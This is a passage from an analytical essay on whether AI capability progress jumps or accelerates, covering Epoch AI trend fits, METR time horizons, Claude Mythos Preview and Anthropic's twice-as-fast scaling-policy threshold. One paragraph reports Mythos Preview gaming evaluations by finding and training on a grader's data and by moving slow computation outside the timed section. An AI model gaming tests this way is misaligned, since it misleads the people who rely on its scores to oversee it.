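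Hanson also saw the arrival of humans as one of a series of increases in the growth rate. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he lists animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From the gaps between them and the size of each speed-up, he estimated that the next change would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. Growth would be dramatically faster, but there would be no jump. Astral Codex Ten notes that he expected the change to come from uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky complains that everyone who reasons from past cases seems to choose a different set. Hanson's series is also short, with only four cases.

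### What each reading predicts for AI

The same event can thus support at least four forecasts, which later data could tell apart:

| What happened to our ancestors | What AI trends should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small improvements to the brain crossed a threshold | Many unrelated abilities take off together after a small change in size or design | Broad ability keeps rising steadily through large changes in size and design |
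| Selection began to favour new abilities | Smooth progress in what developers aim for, with jumps mainly in what they neglect | A large jump in a measure that many well-funded teams were already trying to improve |
| Learning stopped dying with the learner | No leap from size alone, but faster progress if AI retains and shares much more of what it learns | A broad leap with no new data, memory or feedback loop |
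| Growth moved to a faster rate | A lasting change of slope, shared by many developers | One project leaps ahead and stays there, or growth never speeds up |

The readings can overlap, since brains might have crossed a threshold at the same time as selection began to favour culture. They also differ in how strongly contrary evidence would count against them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say where the threshold is, so a smooth trend so far is only weak evidence against their view. Suppose the chance of seeing no break by now is 70% if they are right and 95% if the gradual view is right. Someone who started at even odds and then saw no break should lower their probability for the threshold view to about 42%. A sudden, broad leap in a measure that people were spending heavily to improve would shift the odds much more, and towards the threshold view, because such a leap is so unlikely if Christiano's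 gradual view is right.

### One case, seen from the far side

Even a perfect account of human evolution would describe only one case. Our ancestors' brains grew, their wiring changed, they began to talk, and they lived in larger and better-connected groups. Because these changes came together, we can't separate their effects. If science had arisen several times independently, we could check whether an abrupt change followed whenever brains reached a certain size, or only when language was present.

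We also couldn't have observed a failure, because any species that asks how it became intelligent must belong to a lineage in which that happened. This would be true whether one ape-like lineage in a hundred develops science or only one in a billion. Our existence shows that natural selection can get from an ape to a physicist by small steps. Forecasters need to know how often small steps lead to anything so remarkable, and our existence is much weaker evidence about that.

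Human evolution counts against the claim that a modest change in a mind can never have enormous consequences. In 2008, Yudkowsky used it to argue for little more than that. When a reader asked how *Surprised by Brains* was more than a surface analogy, he agreed that it wasn't, and added, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." His aim was to show how absurd human intelligence would have seemed before it evolved.

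Human evolution also doesn't show that there is a threshold at the human level. If our ancestors crossed one, it lies somewhere between an ape of seven million years ago and modern humans, so an AI might cross it while still much worse than a typical adult at most things. It is even less clear what to expect beyond the human level. AI Impacts observes that humans did not quickly become far more intelligent after reaching human-level intelligence. People usually attribute this to the limits of biological hardware, which AI doesn't share, so AI might not pause there.

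## Looking for breaks in AI capability trends

Human evolution can't settle whether AI will cross a threshold, so we need to look at data on AI's own progress. Almost any noisy graph will seem to contain a break if we choose the curve after seeing the points. A flexible curve can fit past data closely whether or not it describes anything real, so a close fit is weak evidence that the break is real.

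Suppose a score runs 10, 20, 31 and 39 over four years. A straight line misses each score slightly, while a cubic curve passes through them all. For the fifth year, the line predicts 49.5 and the cubic predicts 40. If the real score is 50, the line was the better description, even though it fitted the past less well. A fairer way to compare the curves is to fit each one to the early data and check how well it predicts the later data.

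### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures of AI ability. The first is the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second is METR's time horizon, converted to a logarithm so that doubling at regular intervals appears as a straight line. The third combines several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth comes from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

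Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure:

| Curve | Score at time t | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change rate |
| A line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b free to change at the best-fitting date | Can change rate once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up, but less and less |
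| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up, more sharply if p is large |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The rate grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores over the next six months. It repeated this, adding one model to the data each time, until it reached the end of the record. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error. Epoch AI had chosen six months as its main forecasting distance in advance. It also checked whether dropping any single model would change which curve did best, and it prepared the data in four ways, one of which keeps a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held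 in all four.

Three of the measures had sped up, and WeirdML V2 had not. On those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. If that description is right, AI capabilities jumped and began improving faster at about the same time.

Epoch AI is more certain that progress sped up than about how it did. On each measure, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the best one, and some of them have no break. On a quadratic curve, for example, progress gets slightly faster every month. The best-performing description also depends on hindsight. Nobody could have used it to predict the break, because it needs a line for reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first of those, o1-preview, only in September 2024.

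The cause is uncertain too. In the same few months, developers gave models more computing power for each answer and used much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the speed-up in the ECI in early 2024, before o1-preview, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation. The best-fitting split is still between training methods, and it doesn't correspond to any particular level of human performance.

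WeirdML V2 could be a real exception. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such tasks. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of slope.

#### Why most of the evidence is mathematics and code

The three measures that sped up draw mainly on mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked to improve models at both, partly because software can check the answers. Software can test a program within seconds, so a model can practise on millions of problems and receive a reliable reward each time. Nobody can score a choice of research direction that quickly. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

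Suitable tests are also scarce. To show a trend from 2023 to 2026, a benchmark has to be easy enough for the oldest models to score something and hard enough that the newest ones don't get everything right. Epoch AI calls this shortage the limiting factor in its analysis and wants more benchmarks from other fields. For now, the evidence that AI progress in general has sped up comes mostly from two subjects in which we would expect the largest gains.

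### How METR's time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the AI's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

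Suppose an AI completes 80% of tasks that take a person half an hour, 50% of those that take two hours and 20% of those that take eight hours. Its 80% horizon is half an hour and its 50% horizon is two hours. The AI may finish a two-hour task in much less time, and its horizon doesn't show how long it can work unattended.

An AI's success rate also varies widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can do half of every two-hour job. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the times humans took on its tasks to those of a new employee or freelancer, because the people it pays don't know the project beforehand. Someone familiar with the work would usually be faster.

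#### From seven months to about four

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It noted that growth might have been faster since 2024, but had only six models to judge from. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's January 2026 version, which used more and longer tasks, gave a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for 2025 models alone. A doubling time of 3.5 months means about tenfold growth a year.

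The estimate of when growth sped up has changed. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Those figures suggest gradual acceleration, mostly in 2025. The later estimates, which include newer models and a revised set of tasks, put more of the acceleration in 2024.

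Part of the change could come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while the best models' horizons were in that range, but it can't explain fast growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well above it.

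The human times are also uncertain, but that matters less for the trend. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is still correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time too, but this possible bias remains untested.

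Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* saw a less dramatic trend in the 80% horizon. One saw little progress after GPT-4, a rapid rise as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and then a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a leap on the 50% graph, but on the 80% graph it lay close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. The commenters judged the slope from few points, so their readings are more a reason for caution than an alternative estimate.

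The post argues that the faster rate is temporary and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it took a small share of their computing power. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. Even if the old pace returned after two years, horizons would be about ten times as long as on the original trend, equal to two extra years of progress. A temporary change of slope can therefore leave AI as far ahead as a jump would.

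#### The trouble beyond 16 hours

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until autumn 2026. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people at least eight hours, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the others.

A single measurement can be too imprecise to show whether a trend has changed, as with Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had reached about five hours two and a half months earlier. At the old trend of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown to a little over six hours, and at the new trend of one every four months, to nearly eight. Both values are inside the interval, so the measurement fits either trend or a jump well above both.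 Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026 and concluded in March that this was much too low.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success is hard to check. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. These results support Epoch AI's warning about mathematics and code. But we would need a few years of scores on the new tasks to tell whether models' judgment is improving slowly, or improving quickly from a low level.

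Data on ordinary work give similar grounds for doubt. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. The slower growth is the more serious finding, because messier tasks would lower the horizon without necessarily changing its growth, but it covers only four months. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that on Epoch AI's own work tasks, the two models at the top of the ECI both fell short of the organization's standard for an employee.

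### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest candidate for a recent jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap" in many benchmark scores. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, who could use it to improve security.

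Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes many internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't comparable with those on the public index. To look for acceleration, Anthropic picks a breakpoint, fits one line before it and another after it, and calculates the slope ratio:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint ÷ points gained per year before it

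A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means progress doubled in speed. Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

The range is so wide because the same jump produces a higher slope ratio when it is measured over a shorter period. Suppose an index rises by one point a month, and then a new model scores five points above the trend. Measured from a model released two months earlier, the index gained seven points instead of two, a ratio of 3.5. Measured from six months earlier, it gained 11 instead of six, a ratio of 1.8, and from a year earlier, 17 instead of 12, a ratio of 1.4. The highest figure in Anthropic's range is therefore especially weak evidence that progress will continue at four times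 the old speed.

#### Five months ahead of the old line

A model's distance above the old trend is a better measure of a jump. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic fitted a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead at the old pace. Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the trend's error bars.

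Five months is far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. It is still a lot, because Mythos Preview delivered about seven months of progress only two months after the company's previous model.

The size of the gap also depends on which date we use. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The old line was about 1.6 points lower on that date, so if the early version was as good as the final one, the gap was over seven points.

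#### What could explain the gap

Noise is a real possibility, because most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview. Near the top of a test, a few questions can greatly change the estimated ability. On the ECI's S-shaped curve, a rise from 95% to 98% counts for nearly as much as one from 27% to 50%. Anthropic reports large error bars for the model and says another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the gap bigger or smaller. It found the slope ratio fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models. That makes it unlikely that one odd test produced the whole gap, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by most of the tests.

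Tuning to benchmarks could create such a bias, since Anthropic chose the tests and knows which ones it tracks. Models can also exploit a test directly. In one evaluation, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on them. In another, it moved the slow part of a calculation outside the section the grader timed. Anthropic excluded those runs from the scores. The best evidence that the model really was better comes from outside the index. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, which benchmark tuning alone can't easily explain.

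Mythos was also a new family of models, larger than Opus. If size accounts for most of the gap, we would expect the next Opus to return to the old trend line, as Opus 4.7 did, and the gain to happen only once unless Anthropic keeps building larger families. Size is probably the simplest explanation of the difference between the two models, but Anthropic may instead have applied a new method to Mythos Preview and not yet to Opus.

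Anthropic's explanation is human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had little help from AI. It didn't publish the details, so outsiders can't check this. Anthropic also pointed out that the slope leading up to a model reflects the tools people used to build it, so the ratio in April couldn't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research. Opus 4.7 couldn't show much about that either, because it came out so soon afterwards.

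### The trend after Mythos Preview

Results from later models can show whether capabilities jumped once or are now growing faster. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, its successors should improve at the old rate from the new, higher level, and the slope ratio should gradually fall towards 1. If progress has sped up, the ratio should stay high.

The ratio has stayed high. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used both unreleased and public models, puts it at 1.9 for the period since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

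With a jump alone, we estimate that the index would have gained 19.4 points in a year, with 13.6 coming from the old rate and 5.8 from a jump the size of Mythos Preview's. That is about 1.4 times the normal gain, which is just below the low end of METR's interval and well below its central estimate. This is moderate evidence that the slope changed too.

This evidence isn't stronger because the answer depends on the analysis and on the unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and 1.4 is well within that range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a step at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The internal models rule out that reading.

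Adding internal models can create some acceleration by itself. If a company's best internal model is always a few months ahead of its public one, and the graph includes internal models only towards the end, the last stretch will look too steep. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives a reason to think this effect is small. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That difference would add only about 0.1 to a ratio measured over a year.

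dprkay also redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this matched the data quite well. With so few models, one person's fit can't establish the exact figure, but a jump plus a moderate change of slope accounts for both the gap in April and the high ratio in autumn. Epoch AI's best description of the move to reasoning models also had both parts.

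The acceleration looks smaller when METR includes models from all developers, with the ratio falling to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first is right, some of Anthropic's apparent speed-up comes from its earlier models being scored too low.

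## A threshold written as a number: Anthropic's twice-as-fast rule

The pace of progress at Anthropic also determines whether the company has crossed one of its own safety thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists capabilities that call for stronger precautions. One is AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The version in force since July 8, 2026 puts a number on that acceleration, so it is a good test of how far precision can settle an argument about definitions.

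### What counts as twice as fast

Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The dispute is about the acceleration, which has to meet four conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities.
2. The new rate is double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
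3. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
4. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose in a normal year computing power triples and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Together these gains equal a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years' progress is then an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which is the figure Anthropic gives. Taking "double" to mean 18-fold would give a rate only about 1.3 times the normal one. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear, and called the change minor.

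Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling the rate of progress. If computing power still only triples in a year, doubling the rate of progress requires a 27-fold gain from algorithms, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a similar figure of 2.5 to 3 times the old rate.

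Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments). Tripling the rate of progress through labour alone takes nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold.

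By the same model, doubling researchers' labour would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2 and overall progress by only about 20%. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That increase could be tenfold, but it could also be much smaller and leave the speed-up far short of Anthropic's threshold.

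### What METR saw, and what it could publish

The best outside evidence is METR's assessment of November 5, 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to examine its internal data and interview staff. METR, a nonprofit that relies on donations, took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

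According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the strongest part of the case. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible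 interpretations.

METR was able to publish its AECI estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also considered the redacted evidence, and its overall judgment is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

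If we treat the 95% interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The gap between 1.9 and 2 is also small. The recent trend is about 29 AECI points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. A ratio of 2 would require roughly 1.5 more points over the year, which Anthropic now gains in less than three weeks. Whether the measured ratio passes 2 could therefore depend on whether the company finishes one model slightly earlier or later.

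### A dispute over four months

In a May review, METR (2026) had already found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, though it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could automate all of it, which the doubling rule is meant to catch.

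Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered events up to July 15. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a ratio of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

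METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence.

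Four days later, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a second amendment to the prospectus, filed on November 10, bases this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Yet the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

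Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The words "observe or expect" in the policy allow for this and make the rule more useful as a warning, since a company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would learn of it a year late. But no measurement made on November 10 could show whether the decision was right.

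Even so, the number greatly narrowed the disagreement. People who argue about whether AGI has arrived can differ by a decade or more. Here, the earliest date METR thought plausible was in July, and Anthropic's date was in November. They were also arguing about the same quantity, so each could say what evidence would change its mind.

### Choices the number leaves open

The policy gives a ratio without fixing everything needed to calculate it. These are some of the published estimates:

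| What the estimate covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public and internal models since October 2025 (METR's main estimate) | 1.9 |
| The same question under METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's models before METR added the latest internal ones | about 1.7 |
| One leading indicator from the private August report | 1.97 |

Mowshowitz attributes the 1.7 figure to the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. The rise to 1.9 came from adding more internal models. Including them makes sense for measuring how fast Anthropic is improving, but outsiders who can test only public models can't reproduce the result.

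#### The baseline

METR compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, which could be quite different. Suppose the index rose at 12 points a year in the first half of METR's baseline period and 18 in the second, for an average of 15. A current rate of 29 is then 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the second-half rate. If AI was already contributing significantly by the second half, the baseline should include only the first half, and the ratio is 2.4.

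#### The index

The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether it has passed a threshold. The choice of evaluation can matter a lot. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses Model 2, an internal system that scored only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5 but beat it by 62.8% to 50.3% on a test of whether AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. If so, a general index could understate progress in the abilities that matter most for AI research.

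Better tests are hard to find. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's clearest evaluations can no longer measure improvements because its models do too well on them.

#### The cause

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall ratio is 1.9, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. The policy only requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial share of the acceleration, and 80% easily meets that requirement. If the policy instead required AI to double the pace by itself, the overall ratio would have to reach 2.25 with the same 80% share.

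METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors unrelated to AI assistance probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted and replaced with "non-AI factor".

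The most serious rival explanation, from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused an additional doubling, the fastest developer should now be improving about four times as fast as the old trend, but it isn't.

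This is a good argument, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut it, because a company can change how it trains its models without increasing its total computing power any faster. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit may rebut it, but Cotra says Anthropic redacted them. For now, outsiders should treat the 80% as the judgment of people who saw much better evidence, but remain fairly uncertain about it.

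nostalgebraist's point also affects the baseline. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has "observed" without significant AI help. If that includes OpenAI's pace after 2024, Anthropic is only somewhat above the baseline and nowhere near double. If it covers only Anthropic's own history, the company is close to double.

### Why two?

Doubling has no special significance in the feedback-loop model. A company could be progressing 1.3 times as fast while its feedback loop is strengthening, or three times as fast when the loop is about to run out of easy ideas. The policy's fourth condition, that progress seems likely to accelerate further, addresses whether the loop is strengthening much more directly than the twice-as-fast threshold does.

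The factor of two is therefore a convention. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, so Anthropic would have crossed a threshold of 1.5 by then. It probably wouldn't have crossed a threshold of 3 by November. Choosing either number instead of two wouldn't have changed its models or its research.

The evidence for some acceleration is stronger, because even METR's lowest estimate is above 1. But a faster year doesn't show that there was a jump, or that the whole increase in speed will last. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos Preview, the new slope in the fit with both a jump and a steeper slope was 1.69 times the old one. On that fit, Anthropic could nearly double its usual yearly gain while its underlying pace was still well below double, because the jump happens only once.

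A number set by convention can still be a sensible trigger for precautions, as a speed limit is. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical AI-development work and use AI to search them for security threats and other problems. It also plans ambitious research on security, regular alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review. These measures would also be worth having somewhat below a doubling, and Anthropic says that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures might be sensible.

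The rule's weakness is that Anthropic both writes it and decides when it has been met, much as OpenAI alone could once declare AGI under its agreement with Microsoft. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading laboratory technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, it will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's decision in November is some evidence against that, because the company declared the threshold met even though the wording allowed it to wait.

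### Signs that the feedback is strengthening or fading

A longer record against a fixed baseline would help most. Suppose the pace of progress over the next three half-years is 1.9, 2.3 and then 2.8 times the old rate of about 15 points a year. That would fit a strengthening loop, provided that staff and computing power aren't also growing faster. Ratios of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.3 would suggest that the effect is fading. Moving the baseline forward each year would hide the difference, because a steady fast pace would soon look normal.

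A ratio that stays near 1.9 would be harder to interpret. nostalgebraist's explanation predicts it, since OpenAI's progress was roughly linear after its own speed-up. But Cotra's model allows it too. If ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, AI has to contribute more each year to maintain the new pace. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know how much AI is speeding up researchers as well as how fast the models are improving.

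Anthropic could measure this directly by randomly assigning comparable research projects to use either its newest model or one from a year earlier. If the projects with the older model went nearly as fast, AI assistance would be an unlikely cause of the recent acceleration.

If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should speed up for a second time once its researchers have agents as useful as Anthropic's. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's data from November count against this so far. Its researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor had risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

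That could mean that computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, in which case more AI labour will add little. It could also mean that researchers are choosing better experiments, so each one contributes more. Counting experiments isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but measuring the average improvement from each one could be. If that average rises while the number of experiments stays flat, the feedback may still be strengthening.

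Cost could also weaken the loop. dprkay notes that AI use by an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks to $7,500 a day. Even if OpenAI's true cost is a tenth of that, it can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable, although cheaper models would delay that. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would learn more about the next year from even a rough version of that analysis than from settling whether progress over the last year was 1.9 or 2 times as fast.

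## Whether anything changes when AI passes human performance

Anthropic's rule measures the pace of research at one company, whatever level its models have reached. People who believe in a human-level threshold predict more specifically that something will change at about the point where AI overtakes people. AI has already overtaken people at some tasks, so we can check whether its progress changed speed at that point and what happened in the world afterwards.

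### How long AI took to cross the human range

Five studies that AI Impacts (2020) published in October of that year estimate how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people:

| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to the best people | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | 1957–2006 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | before 1987–2017 |
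| Draughts (checkers) | about 4 | about 38 | about 1956–1994 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | about 0 | about 20, to high professional level | 1998–2018 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | over 14 | 3 | 2012–2015 |

Chess has the best records. Players have Elo ratings, which predict the share of points each will take from an opponent. A beginner's rating is about 800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) says programs passed the best human players in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

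*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best program's rating in 1984 as 1631. The top rating then rose by about 58 points a year until 2006, and by about 47 a year from 2006 until July 2020, when it reached 3558. Progress after the 2006 crossing was therefore about 0.8 times as fast as before. A bigger change may have come around 1984, when programs played at about the level of an average player. If the first complete chess program played at 800 in 1957, programs gained only about 31 points a year until 1984, so the rate then nearly doubled. But the 1957 rating comes from a graph with no stated source.

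The odds of winning changed gradually too. A program that gains 58 rating points a year goes from taking 42% of the game points against the best human to 50% a year later and 58% the year after that.

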